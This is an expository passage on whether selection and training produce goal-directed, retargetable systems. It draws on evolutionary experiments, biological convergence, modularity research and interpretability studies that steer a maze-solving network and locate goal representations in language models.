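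Memory arose in two forms. In some networks it consisted of circulating signals, and small groups of neurons came to specialise in particular choices. In others, one neuron's output fell slowly until it stopped inhibiting another, which then started the next part of the routine. This slow mechanism could carry an agent through as many as 30 earlier states, although it worked more like a timer than a record of events. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparable case in digital organisms that had to use past experience to make decisions. One population evolved a way of counting its steps, though counting was only indirectly related to fitness.

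Lakhman and Burtsev's agents also needed a path of rewards. Their world contained goals of different complexity, and agents earned more when there were more goals. The agents could not access their accumulated reward, so selection shaped their cycles without giving them a measure of success to pursue.

Lakhman and Burtsev say that evolution fails under very frequent random flips because constant change destabilises every strategy. Reachability helps explain this, since a slightly longer cycle is an improvement only if an agent can usually finish it. If the switches keep changing halfway through, the longer cycle earns no more than the shorter one, so selection doesn't favour it.

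### When built-in reflexes get in the way

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, found a task in which supplying reflexes for evolution to build on made the results worse, although both simulations might suggest that designers should do this. Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots often used in education, had one minute to find a patch of food in an arena one metre square. They could detect the food only by driving over it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell which direction the signal came from. The score was the average share of the minute that the robots spent on the food.

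In the simplest condition, a recurrent network with 1,768 evolving parameters had sole control of each robot. In the others, the network shared control with built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. A mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help vertebrates choose between actions, determined which of them had control at each moment.

| Controller | Runs | Average score |
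|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0.587 |
| Network and reflexes, evolved priorities | 3 | 0.362 |
| Network and reflexes, hand-set priorities | 1 | 0.257 |
| As above, with an added feeding reflex | 1 | 0.336 |

The network alone kept each robot on the food for about 13.5 seconds longer than the best version with reflexes. Montes-Gonzalez attributes most of this difference to interruptions away from the food, where the reflexes disrupted the network's search for food and its approach to the partner. The reflexes took control about a third of the time. The avoidance reflex also treated the partner as an obstacle when the two robots should have been sharing the food, but with hand-set priorities, avoidance came before only 5 of 46 departures from the food.

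When the priorities could evolve, selection weakened the reflexes in all three runs. The weight with which a detected obstacle triggered avoidance fell from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. Obstacles also suppressed the network less, and hunger triggered exploration less strongly. These changes were helpful, but after 150 generations these robots still scored well below those without reflexes.

The study contradicts Burtsev and colleagues less directly than it may seem. The instincts they used were only starting values for the 63 weights, so mutation could change all of them. Both of their populations had the same instincts, so they never tested whether the instincts helped. The e-pucks' reflexes were separate programs, which evolution could give less priority but could not rewrite. The result also doesn't count against internal signals, because the network working alone still received inputs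 for hunger and fear. The study used simulated robots, a single cooperative task and three runs in each main condition, so the safest conclusion is that a reflex designed for a solitary robot can obstruct a better solution when success depends on a partner.

The robots' signal also shows how a good solution can be hard to reach. Sending and responding are each useless without the other, so a population that doesn't communicate tends to stay that way. When Montes-Gonzalez evolved networks without reflexes in a larger arena, one run produced robots that signalled almost only while they were on the food, and they scored 0.551. Another run never developed a useful signal and scored 0.387. A third produced robots that signalled nearly all the time when they were away from the food, and they scored 0.229, less than the robots that didn't communicate.

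## How often independent lineages and runs reach the same result

When Montes-Gonzalez evolved signalling robots in the larger arena, one of three runs produced a useful signal. This shows that selection can produce one, but three runs give very little information about how often it does. The usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 1% to 91%. For Burtsev and colleagues' hungry agents, even the number of runs is unknown. The claim that goal-directed behaviour is convergent is about how often it arises, so the evidence for it needs to include the number of attempts.

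### Counting the failures

The attempts have to start independently. All living elephants have trunks, but they inherited them from one ancestor, so they count as one origin. The failures also have to be counted. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the Carnivora, the group that includes cats and dogs, and once each in South American marsupials and in the creodonts, an extinct group of predators. Those five origins would be strong evidence if only six lineages had ever hunted in the way that favours sabre teeth, and weak evidence if 500 had. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that biologists rarely know how many lineages had the opportunity, because they identify convergence only after it has happened. It adds that one could just as easily list types that have evolved only once, such as the platypus, chameleons and octopuses.

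How often lineages converge also depends on how broadly we describe the result. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both extract grubs from wood. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and uses a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye chisels with its teeth and uses a long, flexible finger. They have converged on extracting grubs, but not on the anatomy they use to do it. The broad description is appropriate here because goal-directed behaviour can reach the same end by different means, but describing results broadly also makes convergence easier to find.

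Lineages also differ in how independent they are. Related lineages share genes and developmental processes that make some changes easier than others. Blount and colleagues find that close relatives evolve similar traits more often than distant ones do. The same trait evolving in ten closely related lineages is therefore weaker evidence that the task favours it than the same trait evolving in ten distantly related lineages.

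### Origins of steering and learning

Chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, is among the simplest behaviours that look goal-directed, and it is extremely widespread. Bacteria, amoebae, white blood cells and worms all do it, as do many archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) lists the rotating motor that drives swimming cells as a case of convergence between bacteria and archaea. But the proteins that steer the cell by controlling this motor are related in the two groups, and archaea probably acquired the genes for them from bacteria. So the motor seems to have evolved twice, but the steering system only once.

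Worms steer with neurons and muscles. Bennett's *Five Breakthroughs* describes how the nematode *C. elegans* decides whether to cross an aversive copper barrier by weighing the strength of the food smell against the concentration of copper. The worm's machinery is so unlike a bacterium's that chemotaxis must have evolved at least twice. A firmer count would require tracing the machinery in every group that has chemotaxis.

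Associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, occurs in insects, worms, molluscs and vertebrates. These are all bilaterians, animals whose bodies have matching left and right sides. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* places the origin of associative learning in early bilaterians, over half a billion years ago. If that is right, flies and rats inherited it from a common ancestor and count as one case of its evolution, not two. Mery and Kawecki's flies would then have improved an ability their ancestors already had.

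That dating relied partly on negative results from cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones. The review cited only one positive report, of a sea anemone that learnt to contract its tentacles when a light predicted a shock, and later experiments had not replicated it. But in 2023, Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported associative learning in a box jellyfish, and Gaëlle Botton-Amiot and colleagues reported it in a sea anemone. If these results hold up, learning either is older than the bilaterians or evolved a second time, and knowing which animals can learn isn't enough to tell which.

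The same uncertainty exists within the bilaterians. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* cites evidence that central nervous systems evolved separately in chordates, which include the vertebrates, and in protostomes, which include insects and molluscs. Similar kinds of memory could then be inherited from a common ancestor or have evolved later by convergence, and biologists would have to investigate each case.

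A better candidate for convergence is a richer form of learning, in which an animal remembers whole combinations of stimuli and actions. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* reports the conclusion that arthropods and vertebrates evolved it from simpler associative learning in the mid-Cambrian. That would suggest two origins, both in lineages that could already learn. The inference is indirect because the evidence comes from fossil brains, which preserve anatomy but not behaviour.

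Evidence for actions that pass the devaluation test comes mostly from rats, monkeys and people. These are all mammals and may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor, so the results don't show that it evolved more than once. To find other origins, experimenters would have to test distant groups, such as insects and octopuses, and the relatives that connect them on the evolutionary tree. Even simpler tests can be hard to adapt to other species. *Assessing circuit function in the developing Xenopus tadpole* reports that tests of associative learning are established in rodents, zebrafish, fruit flies, pigs and primates, but that researchers had struggled in earlier studies to establish them in tadpoles. An animal may fail because the test doesn't suit its body, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the ability didn't evolve in its lineage.

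Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object more generally that cognition can't be separated from an animal's senses and movements, which differ greatly between lineages. They argue that much of what looks like convergence reflects the human categories researchers start with. Psychologists who call crows "feathered apes", for example, assume that planning or self-control is the same ability in any brain, whatever body the brain controls. This argument counts against inferring that crows and apes have the same internal mechanism, but they could still reach similar ends, which is all that the definition of goal-directed behaviour requires.

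### Would evolution repeat itself?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that most of evolution's results were unrepeatable. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would reappear in a million replays. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, holds that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". On this view, the problems an environment poses have only a few good solutions, and selection repeatedly produces them. Pitcher plants, for example, evolved in several unrelated genera on waterlogged, nutrient-poor soils.

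Some who share Conway Morris's view expect life on Earth-like planets to look much like life here. Blount and colleagues reply that New Zealand already provides a test. It had no native four-legged land mammals, and kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and giant snails evolved there instead of copies of those mammals. It also has a bat that spends part of its time on the ground and lives rather like a mouse. A defender of convergence could count the bat as a success, so the result of the test again depends heavily on how the animals are described.

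Gould described his thought experiment about replaying evolution in two ways. In one, evolution restarts from exactly the same conditions, so only chance can change the result. In the other, the starting conditions differ slightly, so the replay tests how much history matters. Biologists have run small experiments of both kinds, and Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 studies. Populations under the same conditions usually improved by similar amounts, but their traits varied more, and their mutations varied the most.

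In one of these experiments, Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from twelve populations that had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from each and fed them maltose, a different sugar. The populations' fitness on maltose differed greatly at first but was very similar after 1,000 generations, so selection had largely overcome the effects of their different histories. Blount and colleagues suggest that selection does so less well when populations have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments.

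Gould and Conway Morris disagree less than it seems, because Gould's example was a single species and Conway Morris's "destinations" are ways of solving a problem. Whether optimisation tends to produce goal-directed behaviour is closer to Conway Morris's question. But his long list of convergences can't be used to work out how often lineages reach the same solution, because it leaves out those that faced the same problem and didn't solve it that way.

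### One population in twelve

The longest-running replay experiment has a known number of runs. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh liquid, which contains a little glucose and plenty of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present. All twelve populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness. But only one evolved the ability to grow on citrate, after more than 31,000 generations, and its numbers then increased several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was still the only one after 30 years. The success rate is therefore one in twelve, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38%.

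The success might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. The researchers could test this because they had frozen samples every 500 generations. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski replayed the successful population's evolution thousands of times from 16 points in its history. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. It seems some mutation had made it more likely by then.

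Later work helps explain the delay. Citrate use would have slightly benefited the original bacteria, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much more beneficial that citrate users couldn't have competed. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful for a time. Further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then competition had weakened enough for citrate users to survive and improve.

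Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that history was responsible. Using a different strain of *E. coli*, they obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only carbon source. When glucose was also present, transferring the bacteria weekly instead of daily produced citrate users after one or two transfers. They attribute much of Lenski's long wait to a defective gene in his strain. A cell exports substances such as succinate when it imports citrate, and Lenski's bacteria needed an extra mutation to take the succinate back in. Minnich and Hovde think all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly if Lenski had used the other strain.

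Lenski and others consider these results irrelevant to the original experiment. The results do show that the success rate depends on the starting point and method of selection, since changing both reduced the wait from 15 years to weeks. But they don't explain why, in the same strain and under the same conditions, only later samples evolved citrate use. The replays are therefore still good evidence that history mattered in Lenski's experiment.

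An outcome can depend on history and still be repeatable. If mutation B is useful only after mutation A, and nearly every population acquires A, then nearly every population may go on to acquire B. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that populations evolved in very similar ways even though the benefit of many mutations depended on earlier ones.

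### Why plants and bacteria outweigh animals

If flexible systems generally outcompeted simple ones, we might expect them to make up most of the living world. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon each major group of organisms contains:

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold |
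| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold |
| Archaea | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold |

Plants outweigh animals by more than 200 to one. Even if there were five times as much animal life as estimated, the ratio would still be 45 to one. Tree trunks and other woody stems, which are fairly inactive, make up about 70% of plant biomass, but roots and leaves still contain about 150 billion tonnes.

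These figures refute the claim that flexible systems come to dominate everywhere, because organisms that learn or plan make up a small share of total biomass. But the figures don't count against the feedback claim, since many bacteria steer towards food and plants grow towards light.

The figures also don't show that flexibility is a disadvantage where it occurs. A species succeeds within its niche, the set of conditions and resources it lives on, by doing better than rivals for the same resources. An owl doesn't compete with an oak for sunlight. Humans are a very flexible species, and they have done very well among mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans and their livestock contain over 20 times as much carbon as all wild mammals. Yet humans alone contain only 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, about as much as the world's termites or a single species of Antarctic krill.

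Biomass is also only one measure of success. In the oceans, about one billion tonnes of producers, mainly microscopic, support about five billion tonnes of consumers, because the producers replace themselves within days. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* reports that bacteria and similar cells have the greatest total mass of any group of actively moving organisms, but that animals account for nearly all movement measured as mass times distance. A fairer test of flexibility would compare rivals for the same food. Mery and Kawecki did this and found that their better learners were worse competitors as hungry larvae.

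### Fifty runs of the same task

In simulated evolution, researchers can know about every attempt, including the failures. The block-catching creatures that Albantakis described came from a larger study, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), which used four versions of the task. The researchers ran evolution 50 times for each version, with 60,000 generations per run. Every run started with 100 creatures whose networks had no connections. A creature's score was the share of 128 falling blocks that it correctly caught or avoided.

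| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Runs with a perfect score at the end | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 of 50 | 94% |
| 1 | 2 | 22 of 50 | 94% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 0 of 50 | 83% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 0 of 50 | 80% |

The rate of perfect scores fell from 44% to zero when only the sizes of the blocks changed. Zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't prove that success is impossible. The same caution applies to the 50 digital populations in which Lenski and colleagues rewarded only the most complex function. In the third version of the block task, one run reached a perfect score but lost it before the end.

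The rate also depends on what counts as success and when the researchers stop. In the first version, 37 runs did not reach a perfect score, but the average score shows that many came close. One run stayed at 87.5% for over 40,000 generations and became perfect only around generation 52,000. If the experiment had ended at generation 50,000, that run would have counted as a failure. Lenski's citrate-using bacteria would also have counted as a failure if he had stopped after ten years.

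Perfect networks with feedback between elements varied more than those without it. In the first version, the seven networks without feedback all had the same working connections and showed only two patterns of behaviour. Five of the six with feedback shared a wiring diagram, but all six behaved differently from one another because their elements combined signals in different ways. In the second version, 16 of the 22 perfect networks had feedback between elements, and those 16 had nine different wiring diagrams.

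The networks could have at most four elements between sensors and motors, which limited their memory without such feedback. In the fourth and hardest version, which required memory of at least three earlier moments, all eight runs that scored above 90% had evolved the feedback.

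## Why one mechanism comes to serve many goals

A thermostat with its dial welded in place can still be good at holding its set temperature, so being good at reaching a goal doesn't explain why a system's goal can be changed. The simplest explanation is that a system needs fewer parts if one mechanism can serve many goals.

### Twenty goals and a thousand layouts

Suppose a walker lives in a maze with 1,000 possible layouts, and on any day it may need to reach one of 20 places, such as a well, a nest or a berry bush. A table with a route for every combination of layout and place needs 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 entries. A route-finder that takes the layout as input needs one procedure and 20 descriptions of places. Adding a 21st place requires another 1,000 entries in the table, but only one more description for the route-finder.

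The table also takes longer to improve. If all the combinations are equally common, 200,000 trials test each entry about ten times. Every trial tests the route-finder's procedure, and an improvement that helps the walker reach the well will probably also help it reach the nest.

The walker could instead have 20 route-finders, each fixed to one place. These would also handle all 1,000 layouts, but the walker would need 20 procedures rather than one. So varied layouts favour finding routes over storing them, but they favour a single route-finder with a changeable target only if the goals vary too. If the walker only ever needed to reach the well, a route-finder that could go nowhere else would be just as good, and it could use shortcuts that work only for the well.

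### Heuristics that serve many goals

A general-purpose search, as johnswentworth uses the term, takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for reaching it. His example is a man whose jobs over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The man did most of these jobs only once, so he can't have learnt a separate set of heuristics for each.

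Sharing one search procedure among many goals would save much less if each goal needed its own heuristics. Johnswentworth claims that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, because an environment imposes many of the same constraints whatever someone is trying to do in it. For example, looking for a free hour first helps a busy person plan either a workout or a shopping trip, but it helps with neither if the whole week is free. Solutions to common sub-problems are also reusable. Someone who has worked out how to get to the railway station can use that route on the way to many different cities.

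Chess fits this argument less well. A chess program's rules for generating legal moves would serve any goal, but its method of evaluating positions predicts who will win, and its endgame tables list which positions are won. Neither would help much if the goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible. The program could still search for plans, but would pursue the new goal far less skilfully. Selection for performance at a single goal may therefore favour heuristics that make the system harder to redirect.

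Even a system with only one final goal can benefit from a changeable target, because a search that calls itself on sub-problems has to take each sub-problem as a goal. This argument doesn't require training on many final goals, but it shows only that the system can change its own intermediate targets. The final goal might still be built in so rigidly that nobody could change it without damaging the rest of the system.

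The direct pressure towards generality that Thane Ruthenis described, which comes from unfamiliar situations where failure is fatal, also applies to goals. Suppose the well dries up for the first time in a hundred generations. An animal that can only find its way to the well dies, however compact its route-finder is, while one that can set out for a distant river may survive. Ruthenis thinks the pressure is strongest when selection favours animals that thrive in entirely unfamiliar environments, and he suspects that human intelligence arose this way. Johnswentworth agreed that his own post had missed an important point. The animal must still recognise the river as a substitute for the well, though, and a flexible route-finder doesn't provide that ability.

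### Switching goals during evolution

If selection separates goals from means, that separation should show up in a system's structure. A network is modular if its elements form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. *Evolution of Modularity*, an essay on how such structure arises, mentions that biologists can make a bacterium follow a different chemical by swapping its receptor circuits. The rest of the machinery for swimming up a gradient still works, so changing one part is enough to retarget the bacterium.

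Simulated evolution usually produces tangled networks, but in 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that it produced modular ones if the goal kept switching between problems that shared sub-problems. In one task, a network receives eight inputs, like a tiny retina, and has to detect certain patterns, or "objects", on the left and right halves. Under one goal it reports whether there is an object on both sides, and under the other whether there is one on either side.

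*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that under a constant goal, even networks that started out modular soon evolved extra connections that made them fitter but less modular. When the goal switched repeatedly, the networks evolved a module for each sub-problem. After each switch, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules and left the modules in place.

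A modular network can adapt to the new goal by changing only the part that combines "left" and "right". In a non-modular network, the same connections may help both to recognise an object and to combine the answers, so a mutation that improves one is likely to damage the other. Lineages that adapt within a few generations of a switch leave more descendants, and those lineages tend to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also suggests why evolution towards switching goals can be much faster than towards a constant one.

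It is less clear how much modularity in nature arose this way. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reported that bacterial species from more variable habitats had more modular metabolisms, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned that result.

Kashtan and Alon's result also concerns lineages more than individuals. Each of their networks had one goal, which only mutations in its descendants could change, so the lineage was easy to redirect even though no individual network was steerable. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a closer parallel to an animal with many goals, in which one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, such as in different parts of the body. Modules evolve because they stop one pattern from interfering with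 another, even if the selection criterion stays the same.

### The price of connections

Modular networks can also evolve when the goal never changes. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used the same retina task but kept the goal fixed at detecting objects on both sides. In 50 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, since real connections take material to build and energy to use. This second criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

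| Result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

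Q measures how many more connections fall inside modules than expected in a random network with the same number of connections. For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues started only from networks that already performed perfectly, so better initial performance can't explain why the networks with short connections adapted faster.

The researchers also mapped the best networks they could find for each combination of modularity and amount of wiring. Perfect networks existed at many levels of modularity, which explains why rewarding correct answers alone didn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the least wiring were all highly modular. Selecting for less wiring therefore led evolution to modules, and the ability to adapt quickly came as a by-product.

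This makes modular structure weaker evidence of a history of changing goals. But the two explanations are compatible. Modularity was highest when Clune and colleagues combined switching goals with connection costs, and connection costs mattered most when the goal switched too slowly to have much effect by itself. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found a similar interaction in simulated gene networks, where selection for a second activity pattern increased modularity more if the network had few connections.

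The task also has to be divisible. Connection costs increased modularity even in a task that needed information from all eight inputs at once, but by less than in the retina task. Even a perfectly modular retina network has a separate detector for each side, rather than one detector that can be applied to either side. Modules make parts easier to recombine, but a network that serves many goals with one mechanism also needs a way to set the goal.

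### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a setting inside a trained network. The network has 3.5 million parameters and moves an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. At each step, it takes in a 64 by 64 pixel image of the maze and either moves the agent in one of four directions or keeps it still. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on 100,000 random mazes with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner, which left it with an unintended tendency to steer the agent towards the corner itself.

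Mini and colleagues examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an image, about halfway through its layers. The network has 128 channels at that point, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. By inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's position.

Replacing these channels' activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's most likely move at a crucial junction in 40% of 200 mazes. Using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry some other information too.

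The researchers then set a single activation, at a chosen position in one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They did not retrain the network, so it must have used navigation skills it already had.

To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

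where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to each correct move on the shortest path of t steps to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

These are averages per step, not the share of attempts in which the agent arrived. On a ten-step path, a P of 0.647 gives the agent a 1.3% chance of making all ten correct moves in a row (0.647¹⁰), and a P of 0.695 raises that to 2.6%. The agent could arrive more often than this, because the calculation counts a pause or a brief detour as a failure. P should also be compared with its value in the unedited network, since the agent might have gone to some of the squares anyway. Mini and colleagues found that editing raised P for targets at every distance from the agent's usual path to the corner.

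Steering was only partial, for at least two reasons. The agent was still attracted to the corner, so targets were harder to reach the farther they lay from the path to it. The researchers also had not found every part of the network that tracks the cheese. Moving the real cheese to a square drew the agent there more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, which suggests that the edits left information about the cheese unchanged elsewhere in the network.

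### Cheese, corner or both

Mini and colleagues infer that the network has several goals, and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a junction with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, few steps from the junction, or close to the junction in a straight line.

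The influence of straight-line distance is odd, because an agent that wanted to reach the cheese quickly should care only about the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. They are less confident about this than about the effect of steps, and removing straight-line distance to the junction from the model reduced its accuracy only to 81.7%. Predictable choices don't prove that there are two goals, because a single goal in which both the cheese and the corner had some value would also produce them.

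Experiments that separately altered the agent's attraction to the cheese and to the top-right corner are more informative. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the network was running made the agent much less likely to choose the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing activations in a maze and in a copy whose path reached higher into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent more strongly to the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

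The reverse edits didn't work. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner, so neither vector could both strengthen and weaken its goal. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that the edit changed the network's representation of the maze more than its goal.

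The +5.5 edit raises the same doubt. The smell of cheese can lure a mouse to the wrong corner, but the mouse still wants cheese. The edited network is steerable in the sense that a small internal change sends it competently to a new place. But nobody showed that it could seek a different kind of object, which would be a more demanding test of the many-goals claim.

### Plans and goals in other networks

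Later studies have found targets that affect more than the next few steps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They could read from its activations which way it would later push a box off each square. Together these predictions formed routes from boxes to marked squares, and the network sometimes revised a plan by assigning a box to a different marked square. The researchers could steer the network by altering these plans.

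Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Sets of learnt weights extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can form. These weights represent how moves change positions, and the network applies them wherever the boxes and targets are. That is close to the economical route-finder with 20 descriptions of places. But this reuse of weights is partly the engineers' work, because a convolutional network, the type used for both the maze and Sokoban, is built to apply the same weights at every position in a grid.

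In a language model, a goal can be more abstract than a position on a grid. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose outputs represented the next task before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied these outputs from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same operation in up to 96% of cases. That figure may be too high, because another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. The transfer is still notable because the same goal produced different code that suited the C++ program.

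As in the maze network, the information was spread over many components. Blocking the 122 heads from reading the task had little effect on the model's performance, but blocking a broader set of 250 reduced it sharply. The model also seemed to keep returning to the written instructions for its next step, instead of carrying the goal forward internally. This fits a point in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), that a system's goal need not be stored entirely inside it. This reliance on the instructions may also help explain why people can redirect language models by giving them new ones. But models of this size didn't reliably persist through unexpected obstacles, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a changeable target than of fully goal-directed behaviour.

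The results of all these edits could be misinterpreted. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that edits often push a network into states it would not reach naturally, which can activate pathways that normally play no part in the behaviour. The +5.5 edit may have this problem, since the researchers chose the value by trying different strengths. Replacing activations with ones from another maze is less risky because the network produced those values itself, although the combination could still be unnatural. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of such research, adds that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the type of network. An edit that redirects one network may therefore fail on another that performs the same task equally well.

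### One planner or many drives

Selection might instead produce a separate drive for each recurring need, with its own trigger and response. In a simple example from Burtsev and colleagues, simulated agents' energy level determined whether they fed or mated. Each activity had its own reflexes, and no planner served both.

When there are few goals, separate drives can take fewer bits to specify than a shared planner. Suppose the planner takes 10,000 bits plus 10 for each goal description, while a simple drive for one goal takes 300. For 20 goals, the planner needs 10,200 bits and the drives need only 6,000. The planner takes fewer bits only if there are at least 35 goals. Optimisation can also reach drives more easily through small improvements, since the first 300-bit drive is useful immediately, whereas half a planner may be useless. Drives can also be fast because they don't involve planning.

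Separate inherited drives don't readily explain how people pursue goals that selection never rewarded. They can't explain how the man did his odd jobs, for example, because none of those jobs corresponds to a need that his ancestors regularly had. One alternative is the shared planner. Another is that several drives compete to set the target for the same route-finder, much as hunger and thirst can send an animal to different places along the same remembered paths. An experimenter could test for this arrangement by letting a hungry animal explore a maze that contains both food and water, then making it thirsty. If it goes straight to the water, it can use what it learnt while hungry to satisfy its thirst. If it has to learn the route from scratch, the two drives probably don't share a map.

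The maze network seems closer to this mixed design than to a planner with one changeable goal. The researchers could weaken its attraction to cheese and strengthen its attraction to the corner independently, and editing the cheese channels could send the agent to many different squares. But they didn't establish that both attractions use the same route-finding machinery. The pull towards the corner might be little more than a habit of going up and right where possible, and the agent's poorer performance on targets far from that path doesn't rule this out.

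If many systems have several drives, they will be harder to redirect than a system with one planner and one goal. Redirecting them may require finding every drive that influences the behaviour and every copy of the information about the target. Changing only one of these could produce partial steering like that in the maze, where the agent moved towards the new target in some layouts and went to the corner in others.

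## What broad competence implies about world models and planning

A route-finder that can lead a walker to 20 different places must contain some information about the maze. But the ability to reach many goals does not by itself show that a system contains a world model, meaning information that predicts how the system's surroundings change when it acts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term to everything from learned simulators to video generators. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because a planner needs to know both where things are now and what would happen if it acted on them.

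### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that responds to a system's state to keep some outcome steady. The slogan suggests, for example, that a good thermostat must contain a model of the room.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem proves much less. The theorem relies on several strong assumptions, and "good" means only that the regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Under those assumptions, a good regulator must respond to the same state in the same way every time. Suppose a cold room ends up at 20 degrees if the regulator turns on the heater and at 10 degrees if it doesn't. A regulator that decides by tossing a coin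 makes the temperature less predictable than one that always does the same thing. In the theorem, the regulator's model of the system is its list of states and the response to each.

But the list may give the same response for every state. A tortoise that withdraws into its shell at every disturbance gets a steady outcome, yet nobody could learn anything about foxes or falling stones from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept consistent responses as meaningful evidence of a world model. The regulator also has only one task, and a theorem that supports the slogan would have to assume competence at more than one.

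### Either-or goals

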